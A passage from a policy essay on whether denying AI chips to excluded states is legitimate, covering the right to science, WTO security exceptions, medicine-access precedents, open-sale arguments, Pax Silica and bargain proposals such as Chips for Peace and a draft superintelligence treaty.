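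Need also limits how much compute the right could cover. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the human-rights claim "capped" because it is strong while people lack basic goods and disappears once they have them. It might justify enough chips for clinics, schools and crop forecasts in Zambia, but would do little for a Brazilian bank that wants to keep up with an American one, and even less for frontier training. To get beyond the cap, they turn to moral arguments that don't depend on need. One is that where people are born is a matter of luck, and technology could make their chances fairer. Another contrasts the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for over a century while mothers and babies died, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its 1959 seat belt for free. These are good moral reasons to share, but a court could not enforce them, and compute, unlike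 a seat belt, could be used to build weapons.

The fourth step faces three legal objections. One is that the Covenant's duties are progressive, so a state must work towards the right as its resources allow but need not fulfil it at once. That is true of what states must provide, but a duty to stop interfering requires no budget and can apply immediately. The committee also presumes against steps backward, such as changes in law that reduce international collaboration on science. New controls on chips that universities could previously buy would seem to be such a step.

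Another objection is that states owe these duties mainly to people in their own territory. The committee clearly thinks that states also owe something to people elsewhere, but lawyers disagree about how much and to whom. Achermann and Besson's *International cooperation under the human right to science* centres on this question. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe one common answer, that people's own state is responsible first and the duty passes to other states when it cannot fulfil it. The United States would then be an obvious candidate to take on the duty, since it has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers (The Next Web, *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern*, 2026). But this is an argument for a duty to provide help, which the United States could meet with money, medicines or access to its models. Excluded states have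 a better case if they ask only that it stop blocking sales. TSMC would be willing to make chips for a Malaysian university, so allowing the sale would cost American taxpayers nothing.

The third and simplest objection is that the United States is not bound by the Covenant. President Carter signed it in 1977, but the Senate has never approved it. A country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before ratifying it, but it would be a stretch to say that chip controls do that. Excluded states can reply that other suppliers are bound. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined the Covenant, and Taiwan wrote it into domestic law in 2009, although the UN would not accept Taiwan's ratification. That reply helps China more than Brazil, because the main Dutch and Japanese controls are on chipmaking machines, and China is the country trying to make chips.

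Even if all this succeeds, the supplier can still defend itself at the last step by justifying the refusal. Article 4 of the Covenant allows limits that are set by law, compatible with the nature of the right and meant solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". It doesn't mention national security, but preventing an engineered epidemic would surely count as welfare. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also accepts the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against grave or irreversible harm before scientists are certain of it.

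The committee adds that a limit must be proportionate, and that a state with several effective means must choose the least restrictive. This reply helps excluded states most. A cap on a whole country, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, blocks every chip beyond the first 50,000, regardless of the buyer. Checking buyers and inspecting data centres would block fewer harmless buyers, so a supplier would have to show that such checks don't work well enough. It would also have to show that the purpose is safety, since it is hard to see how keeping American companies ahead promotes the welfare of people in Brazil.

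The argument still supports a duty not to block the compute that people need for basic services and for taking part in science, unless there is a good security reason. It doesn't give a state a right to as many chips as its neighbour has.

### China's trade complaint and the security exception

Obligations under trade law do not depend on another country's need, and the United States is bound by them. On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations with the United States at the WTO over the chip export controls introduced that October. According to the US Trade Representative, the complaint covered advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technology. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was defending its legitimate interests and that the controls threatened global supply chains.

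Two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, appear to favour China. Article XI forbids most limits on exports other than taxes, and Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to anyone. Requiring export licences for some countries but not others is hard to reconcile with either rule, so the United States depends on an exception.

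Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that the words "it considers" let each country judge for itself. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue, USTR repeated that national security is not a matter for WTO review.

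WTO dispute panels have rejected that view. The first to rule on it, in 2019, held that a panel decides for itself whether one of the three situations exists. The country then has wide freedom to define its security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and its action is plausibly connected to them. Another panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia, which had relied on a similarly worded exception in TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

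| Country that relied on a security exception | What it had done | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (April 2019) | Restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and beyond | Allowed, because relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 |
| Saudi Arabia (June 2020) | Kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, and failed to prosecute people who pirated its broadcasts | First action allowed; second had no plausible link to security |
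| United States (December 2022) | Put tariffs on steel and aluminium | Not allowed, because a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency |
| United States (December 2022) | Required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China" | Not allowed, because the tension over Hong Kong was not grave enough |

China filed its complaint about the chips three days after the steel ruling. No panel has ruled on it, and China might not win. The Hong Kong ruling suggests that rivalry alone does not count as an emergency. But the United States could also rely on the clause about goods that supply a military, which these rulings did not settle. That clause fits chips bound for a Chinese weapons laboratory much better than chips bound for an insurance company in Shanghai.

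Brazil or Malaysia would have a better complaint than China, since nobody accuses them of arming against the United States. They could still lose, because the United States would argue, at least plausibly, that it needs licences to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The restrictions in the Russian case likewise affected Kazakhstan, which had no part in the quarrel. The exemption for American-owned companies in the November 2026 rule would be harder to defend, although the reports these companies must file give the department a security reason for it. The panels' test is much easier for a supplier to pass than the committee's, because it requires only a plausible link to security, even if a milder measure would have worked as well.

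Winning a WTO case might not help much either. The losing country can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020 because the United States blocked new appointments. In January 2023 the United States appealed both rulings against it, which left them without legal force. The panels' reasoning can still influence what other governments regard as a fair use of the security exception, but it cannot force anyone to export chips.

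### Why the claim to medicines succeeded

Poor countries have won a dispute like this before. In the 1990s, the TRIPS agreement required WTO members to grant twenty-year patents, including on medicines. By 2000, a year's treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 at the patent holders' prices, and most people who needed it lived in countries where almost nobody could afford it. Drug companies sued South Africa over a law that would have let it obtain cheaper medicines, and the United States brought a WTO complaint against Brazil over its patent rules.

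In November 2001, WTO members agreed in the Doha Declaration that governments should interpret TRIPS to protect public health and promote "access to medicines for all". The Declaration confirmed that a government may issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. The committee now cites the Declaration as a model of how the right to science should limit property rights.

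The moral claim was powerful, but other things helped it succeed. The Indian company Cipla was ready to make the drugs, and in February 2001 it offered HIV treatment to Doctors Without Borders for $350 a year, which showed how little of the old price was the cost of production. The demand was also modest, because TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences and developing countries were asking the others to confirm a right they had on paper. They had bargaining power as well, because the United States and Europe wanted a new round of trade talks and could not start one without them. The richest countries had also just undermined their own position when, after the anthrax attacks that autumn, American and Canadian officials considered overriding Bayer's patent on an antibiotic for far fewer patients than Africa had.

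Excluded states have some of these advantages in seeking AI chips. They can show that suppliers make exceptions for themselves, as with the exemption for American companies. Some have minerals, energy or markets that the suppliers want. But no manufacturer is ready to make advanced chips at a thirtieth of the price, as Cipla was with HIV drugs. A compulsory licence on Nvidia's patents would be useless to Brazil without a factory like TSMC's. Chip exports also raise the fear that a buyer will pass the chips to a hostile army, which was not a concern when South Africa sought HIV drugs.

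The later history of the medicines rules also shows how much factories matter. In 2003 WTO members agreed that countries without a drug industry could import medicines made abroad under a compulsory licence. For many years the only shipment under that system was one of HIV drugs from Canada to Rwanda. During the Covid pandemic, India and South Africa proposed suspending patents on vaccines and treatments. Negotiations lasted from October 2020 to June 2022 and produced a narrow waiver for vaccines after the worst shortages were over. In a later UN Human Rights Council report, the UN human rights chief pointed to the unequal supply of vaccines and called for a dramatic overhaul of intellectual property rules. The newest vaccines were hard to copy even with access to the patent, because they required specialised equipment and skills that few companies had, and AI chips are even harder to copy.

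## The case for selling widely instead of rationing

A government that cannot get chips through the courts may still be able to buy them, because chipmakers want to sell them. Nvidia, Microsoft, several policy analysts and the US administration that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule have argued that caps on friendly states are unjustified and self-defeating. They think most of the grievance would disappear if suppliers sold chips on ordinary commercial terms.

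The companies stood to gain from selling widely. Nvidia would have sold fewer chips under the caps. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that this would take Oracle over the limit of 7% of a company's chips in any one middle-group country. Microsoft's interest was mixed. It runs data centres in capped countries such as Poland and Indonesia, but it would probably have qualified for the rule's most generous approval and gained an advantage over smaller rivals. The companies' arguments could still be right, but the analysts with less at stake are more reliable sources.

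### Objections to the caps

Ten days after the Biden administration announced the rule, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that it created an artificial scarcity of chips in about 150 countries. A quota raises the price of whatever it limits, and the sellers who are allowed to supply it keep the difference. Brookings expected those sellers to be a few approved American cloud companies and predicted that they would lobby officials to keep competitors out. It called them a "cartel", a word non-aligned critics had long used for supplier states.

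Brookings also calculated that three countries at the 7% limit would take up most of the 25% that an approved company could put in the whole middle group. Each company would therefore probably concentrate on three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and most other countries would get very little. Even those three would often run short. The shortage would also affect work unrelated to AI, since the same chips are useful for graphics and for analysing large data sets.

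CSIS calculates that the quota of 50,000 H100s would have covered about 13,000 of the newer GB300s. Those 13,000 GB300s can do as much computing as 50,000 H100s, but a country with a fixed amount of compute falls behind as others add more.

Defenders of the rule could answer that few capped countries had any chance of building a leading AI model. CSIS replies that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. This objection is about status, so it would apply even to a country that never came close to its quota.

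### The prediction that buyers would turn to China

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that every country needs AI, so a capped country would look for another supplier. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* quotes his warning that China would spread its AI as it had spread its 5G telephone equipment a decade earlier. Brookings predicted that American companies would lose sales that pay for the next generation of chips to Chinese companies. Engineers write software to suit the chips they have, so if a country started with Huawei's chips, switching to American ones would be expensive even after the United States had lifted the cap. American technical standards would lose influence, and resentment in the capped countries would outlast any gain in security.

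This argument depends on a Chinese supplier having chips to spare. CSIS thought in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. It expected capped states to move away more slowly, by jointly building AI systems that were good enough for most purposes and independent of both the United States and China.

Nobody can fully test these predictions, because the United States never enforced the caps. Some evidence suggests that, at first, China mostly could not have supplied the buyers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not completed a sale. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*,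 explains that American controls had left Chinese companies short of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they were giving up markets such as India to meet demand at home.

If the controls on China keep it from exporting many chips, a capped Brazil may resent its quota and still have nowhere else to go. The caps could then be unjust without defeating themselves. But the shortage may not last. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that countries in the Global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. Some of those choices are less independent than they look, since the large new data centres in the Gulf rely on American chips.

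CSIS also predicted that the caps would push countries towards open models, which anyone can download and the rule did not control. It expected China to benefit as the main contributor. Chinese developers have since become the leading source of such models, but the caps can't be the cause because they were not in force when this happened.

India's conduct suggests that resentment can fade quickly. India complained about its place in the middle group in January 2025, and 13 months later it joined an American technology coalition. Bhandari nonetheless expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States.

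### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote AI exports in July 2025, and the department launched the American AI Exports Program that October. The program aims to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. They had submitted 78 proposals by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected and called the programme part of "a race America has to win". IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) also reports that officials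 worried about having too few staff.

On 16 November 2026, the department chose the first 33 groups for the scheme, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American commercial diplomats show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of packages. If a customer chooses one, the sellers get priority help from the US government, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

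A foreign government can take part in this programme only as a customer. Where a sale needs a licence, the programme offers a quicker review but does not guarantee approval. The Center for Data Innovation warned that prepackaged bundles would treat countries as clients and suggest that the United States valued them mainly for their use in its rivalry with China. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration not to use the scheme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, because countries that companies already overlook would gain nothing.

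### Pax Silica

Governments can join Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department set up in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. India signed in February, and the European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule would have capped AI chip exports to 17 EU members.

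Two more statements followed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the first, on AI policy, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the second.

| Document | Signatories | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Data centres and networks free from control by "countries or entities of concern"; joint action against subsidised overcapacity and dumping |
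| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Coordinated protection of AI technology and infrastructure, with five proposed working groups |

The benefit to members is vaguer. Under the founding text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text doesn't define a trusted partner or mention any quantity of chips. Bhandari welcomed it in March as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule because it didn't yet carry a licence requirement.

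The projects so far are small. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, listed $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing course designed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines in an interview with the Indian news agency IANS (carried in Prokerala's *AI security*, 2026). In March 2026 the department also announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent.

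Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub in their country that would cover about 3,000 football fields. A government's signature is therefore only partial evidence that its people accept the arrangement.

China is outside the Pax Silica coalition, and Brazil was not among the founders. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* cites critics who object that the coalition also leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada had been one of the 18 favoured countries under the Diffusion Rule, while India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which both signed the San Francisco Declaration, had been in the capped group. Other governments would struggle to learn from this record what earns American trust.

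### Poor buyers and dependent buyers

Open sale helps countries that can pay. CSIS puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, not including buildings and electricity. Lifting a quota of that size matters a lot to India but hardly at all to Malawi, which could not have afforded that many chips anyway. Supporters of open sale can point to mobile phones, which spread through poor countries because they became cheap, without any supplier having promised them. AI might spread the same way if people can rent a little of it at a time, though they would then depend on whoever owns the data centre.

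Dependence is also at least partly a stated aim of the policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce wants the world's next AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values". Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency* reports that Helberg presents Pax Silica as a rejection of "weaponised dependency", but buyers may reasonably suspect that he objects mainly to dependence on China. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa developing their own data infrastructure and language models to avoid "technological vassalage" to either side.

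Sellers can reply that all trade creates some dependence and that these buyers chose it. This is fair when a country buys chips outright, because it can normally keep running them after a quarrel. The reply is weaker for a full-stack package, in which the models, the security and much of the software come from companies that must obey the US government. A more complete package gives the supplier more to take away later. Bhandari therefore thinks the United States should assure buyers that it will not withdraw the technology arbitrarily. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no such assurance.

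### The return of licensing

The administration that rescinded the caps also issued the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department announced the licence requirement and named the 33 groups that would sell American AI abroad.

The caps were introduced because of smuggling, which is also the best argument for them. CSIS interpreted them as an admission that officials could not police every shipment, so they would limit the total number of chips abroad to leave fewer that could be smuggled. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 each, the $7.5 billion worth of chips that Megaspeed allegedly passed on would amount to 300,000 H100s, or six times a country's three-year quota. The comparison is rough because newer chips cost more and some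 of the purchases may have come before the quota would have applied. Still, an enforced quota might well have made smuggling on that scale much harder.

A quota would have limited every honest buyer in Singapore as well as the smugglers. Supporters of open sale can therefore accept licences aimed at smugglers and still oppose quotas. The rule's exemption for companies with American parents is harder for them to defend, because a Singaporean company that must wait for a licence is not competing on ordinary commercial terms. Singapore was put on the list even though it had helped to found Pax Silica and had accepted its conditions on data centres.

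## The case for a bargain: access in return for restraint

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration but remained subject to American chip licensing. Several writers on AI governance prefer a more explicit bargain, in which governments accept limits on dangerous AI in exchange for access to the technology. On this view, denying chips can be legitimate only if the states that accept limits get something in return.

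### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower offered a nuclear version of this bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Since 1946, American law had kept almost all nuclear technology secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain had built their own bombs anyway. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and power generation. Congress allowed exports of civilian nuclear technology in 1954, and the agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. It never held the large stock of uranium he had described, because suppliers mostly dealt with buyers directly.

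A government that received help promised not to use it for military projects. At first the promise covered only that help, not the rest of the government's nuclear activities. A government that wanted no help made no promise and was no worse off than before the speech.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes the speech as a model for AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to found a group whose members would make three commitments:

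- to regulate frontier AI at home, so that nobody develops or releases a system that could cause a global catastrophe;
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with members in the Global South;
- to stop non-members from undermining the other two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The group would leave models without dangerous capabilities to each member's own laws. But it would enforce its rules mainly by controlling chips, which O'Keefe concedes have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

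He wants benefit sharing to legitimise the whole package and to compensate members for the burdens of regulation. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to AI models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity for inference, training for local staff, and cash. He thinks these states should take the lead in saying which benefits they want and should help shape the entire agreement from the start, partly because many people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

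O'Keefe also worries that a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave the group. Suppliers can guard against this by sharing only what they can switch off, such as access to a model in an American data centre. The benefits that are safest for suppliers to share therefore leave the recipient most dependent on those suppliers.

Members would negotiate common standards, write them into their own laws and submit to inspections and reviews by other members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, and would then lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe would admit most states that accept the terms, but leaves open whether members must be democracies. He thinks the group would be seriously weakened without China if China managed to build its own chip industry.

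Chips for Peace differs most from Atoms for Peace in what happens to a state that declines to join. Eisenhower offered technology that most recipients could not have bought from anyone. In July 2024, when O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace, most governments could still buy AI chips on the open market, so a state that declined could lose access it already had.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, links chips to compliance more directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards, check whether states follow them and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

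The agreement would need only a few members to work, because few states control the supply chain. Buyers also could not stockpile enough chips to ignore the agency for long, because chips go out of date within a few years.

A government that wants a national data centre needs the restricted chips. Belfield considers the restriction narrow because these chips are only about one in 400,000 of all the chips in the world, but the rest, which are in things like phones, cars and washing machines, can't take their place.

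A state that complied would mainly get permission to buy chips. The agency would also help with skills and computing infrastructure and support projects for the public good, though Belfield doesn't say how much help it would give. Permission might be enough for Brazil, but Malawi would also need someone to pay for the chips.

Belfield admits that critics could make the same charges against the agreement as they make against the NPT, that it is arrogant and unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI, might resent it. He answers that American chip controls already affect the whole world and have bipartisan support, so they will continue with or without an agreement. His proposal would at least give a refused state a way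 to qualify.

That would improve on the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not say how a country could join the favoured group. But it is weaker as a defence of the agreement's legitimacy, because the suppliers who would run the agreement also imposed the controls it would relax. The agency would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the European Union, so Brazil would be applying to a body that other governments had designed. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

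Elsewhere in the paper, in comparing projects to build frontier AI, Belfield defines a legitimate process as one that people widely accept as fair and that distributes the benefits broadly. The Secure Chips Agreement would be unlikely to meet that definition unless the agency had substantial benefits to share.

### A treaty that would also bind the suppliers

O'Keefe and Belfield would let the leading states go on developing frontier AI under regulation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would stop them. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. (The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction.)

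The draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that dozens of models had already passed by mid-2025. It also bans some AI research. A new agency would review runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, according to a calculation in the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the same efficiency, a national data centre with 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under six hours. Its owners could use it to run existing models for hospitals and banks but train very little.

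The agency would presume approval for chip sales to any party to the treaty, so long as it could track the chips, and presume refusal for sales to non-parties. It would not presume approval for sales of chipmaking machines, even to parties, because a state could use them to build up its own chip supply and then withdraw from the treaty. Non-parties could still rent chips in monitored data centres, though the notes suggest that parties could ban this too.

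A party could also sabotage or bomb a state's data centres as a last resort, whether or not that state had signed, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limit without permission has this aim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore describes being able to make and own chips without facing such attacks as a "positive incentive to join". A state that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters or let the agency oversee their destruction.

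The threat makes this the harshest of the proposals towards outsiders, but it is also the most equal in what it forbids, because the United States and China would have to stop frontier training along with everyone else. They would also give up the most. Other states would have a real say too. Each party would have one vote in a general conference, which would elect ten of the 15 members of an executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats but would have no veto.

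A later version gives up most of that equality. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an executive council that would begin with only the United States and China, which could admit others. Each member would have a veto. They argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Under the agreement, a Brazilian university wanting to train a modest model of Brazilian Portuguese with just over 10²² operations would normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. To persuade other states to join, Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use sanctions if that failed.

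| Proposal | Main restriction | What members get | Who decides | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules for dangerous frontier models | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Members negotiate standards and enforce them at home | Lose access to frontier chips and cloud computing |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Safety and security rules for frontier training | Permission to buy the best chips, with some practical help | An agency, probably made up of American allies | Cannot buy those chips in quantity until they comply |
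| Draft treaty | No training above 10²⁴ operations, for anyone | Permission to buy chips for monitored sites | A council of 15 with one vote each | Sellers normally refuse them; parties may attack a superintelligence project |
| Later version of the treaty | The same limit | AI infrastructure for permitted uses | The United States and China, each with a veto | Face export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of any such project |

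### What suppliers could share

Only O'Keefe says much about benefits beyond permission to buy, and he admits that nobody yet knows what a just scheme would look like. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys the options and identifies three motives for sharing. One is to help poorer countries grow faster. Another is to help them become able to develop and regulate technology for themselves, which the report calls technological self-determination. Governments of leading AI states may also share for strategic reasons, such as winning allies, opening markets or persuading others to adopt safety standards.

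They also distinguish three things that suppliers could share:

- the resources for developing AI, including compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- access to finished AI systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or models that anyone can download;
- money, from company profits or taxes on them.

Providing compute would come closest to restoring what an excluded state has lost. Dennis and colleagues doubt that leading states would buy chips for other governments. They instead suggest a common pool of computing power, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN, or subsidies for developers who rent cloud computing.

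One of the five difficulties the report identifies is that sharing may be redundant, because AI is spreading through the market anyway. For example, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model. But in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month. This was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast.

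Sharing may also be very hard to bring about, since companies and governments would have to act against their own interests. Even a generous supplier may achieve little by sharing one thing at a time. Chips are of limited use without engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

Sharing AI may increase risks by helping people misuse it or by bringing more competitors into a race. Rivalry between states makes sharing harder, because suppliers will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their power. Suppliers may also use sharing to coerce recipients, by waiting until a country's public services depend on their models and then threatening to cut off access.

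### Which benefit answers which complaint

Cheap access to models is a good answer to the complaint that denial slows growth. A clinic in Zambia that needs help reading scans can use a model running in another country, even if no one in Zambia owns an advanced chip. But access is a poor answer to the complaint about dependence, because the model's owner decides what it will do and what it costs, and the owner's government can cut off access, as the US government briefly did in June 2026.

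Models that anyone can download are an exception, because nobody can take them back. But a country still needs compute to run them at scale, so they are worth less to a state that cannot get chips.

Chips on a country's own soil do more for self-determination than access to a model does. Local engineers can train models on local languages and keep medical records in the country. The benefit shrinks if the chips contain monitoring devices or need a supplier's permission to keep running. Dennis and colleagues recognise that conditions that make sharing safer also limit the independence it is supposed to create. Subsidised cloud computing falls in between. It lets engineers build their own models, but the supplier can end it as easily as access to a model.

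Money gives the recipient the most choice, because a government could spend it on power lines or schools if it needed those more than AI. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that money may not address concerns about self-determination. Denial makes this problem worse, because a government that cannot get an export licence cannot use the money to buy chips.

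None of these benefits gives an excluded state a say in the rules, and a club could share them generously while still making every decision itself. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest "sharing governance" as a further benefit. Sharing benefits also wouldn't answer the charge that suppliers favour their friends, unless every state that met the same conditions got the same terms. Chips for Peace comes closest to answering both complaints, if O'Keefe's recipients really helped to write the agreement and membership did not depend on alliances.

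### Is the benefit owed, paid or given?

O'Keefe wants benefit sharing to make the restrictions legitimate and to persuade more states to join, and he personally considers spreading the gains from AI a moral imperative. These reasons lead to different terms. Suppliers might owe the benefit as a matter of fairness, offer it as an inducement or give it as aid.

The argument from fairness is that states which accept limits make a sacrifice for everyone's safety. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. If that applies to states, suppliers first owe restraint of their own, which the draft treaty would require but a one-sided chip ban would not. Where suppliers keep freedoms that other states give up, they owe those states something to make up the difference.

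How much they owe each state depends on the aim. If the aim is to compensate states for what they lose from the restriction, India should get a lot, because it might otherwise have trained frontier models, and Malawi should get almost nothing. If the aim is to divide the gains from cooperation fairly, as Franck's account of fairness suggests, Malawi has a much stronger claim. O'Keefe seems to want both, since he speaks of compensation but directs the benefits especially to the Global South.

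On either measure, suppliers could not fairly demand unrelated favours, such as a vote at the UN. If they stopped providing the promised access, the other states would have good reason to consider themselves released from their commitment to restraint. A state that refused to join because the terms were unfair would have a legitimate complaint, but one that relied on everyone else's restraint while building dangerous systems would be a free rider.

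An inducement works like a purchase. Suppliers pay whatever it takes to get a state to join, so most of the money goes to states that could cause trouble by staying out. A state like Malawi gets little, and a government may be tempted to start a risky AI project so that others will pay it to stop. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing AI technology with a state that is behind could bring it close enough to the leaders to make racing worthwhile, which makes money or finished products a safer form of payment. A state that refuses the offer has done nothing wrong, and the suppliers can improve the offer or give up.

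The bargain works only if the suppliers offer something the buyer would otherwise lack. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could impose new trade controls and then offer to ease them in return for concessions. Suppose Brazil could have bought 100,000 chips on the open market, but the suppliers stop all sales and then offer 60,000 chips if Brazil accepts inspections. Brazil would get 60,000 more chips than under the ban, but 40,000 fewer than on the open market, and it would have to admit inspectors. Its agreement would be poor evidence that it thought the terms fair.

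The suppliers could reply that the open market is the wrong comparison, because nobody is entitled to buy technology that endangers others. That is persuasive for chips that Brazil would have used in a hazardous training run, but it doesn't justify making Brazil accept limits in return for chips that its banks and hospitals would have used safely. The draft treaty raises the same problem more sharply. A state that joins and keeps to the limits can own large clusters of chips without giving others grounds to attack them, but not being attacked counts as a benefit only if the attack would have been justified.

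Aid has the simplest terms. The donor decides what to give and may stop giving it. The natural way to choose recipients is by need, so Malawi comes before India. A state that declines aid goes without it and deserves no penalty. But giving aid cannot make denying a state compute legitimate. If a supplier had no right to stop Brazil from buying chips, paying for clinics in Malawi, or even in Brazil, would not give it that right.

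The claim that denial is legitimate only as part of a bargain depends on the fairness argument, and even then it is too strong. A narrow restriction that kept an engineered virus out of everyone's reach would make people safer in the states that accepted it, so those states would need little else in return. A broader denial stops more ordinary work, and added safety can make up for a smaller share of that loss.

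A bargain also does not help justify denying chips to a state that never agreed to it. The benefits go to members, and an outsider's refusal to join does not make its hospitals' use of chips dangerous. Suppliers would still have to show that selling to that state would put others at risk, just as they would without a bargain.

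## Can frontier training be restricted without restricting ordinary use?

The catastrophic-risk argument is mainly about frontier training, while hospitals, banks and tax offices mostly run models that someone else has trained. If suppliers could refuse only the compute for frontier training, an excluded state would keep nearly all the compute its economy needs, and its complaint about development would be much weaker. It could still object that it had no say, or that it depended on models trained elsewhere. But Brazil would be giving up something it could mostly do without, as most of the states that gave up nuclear weapons did.

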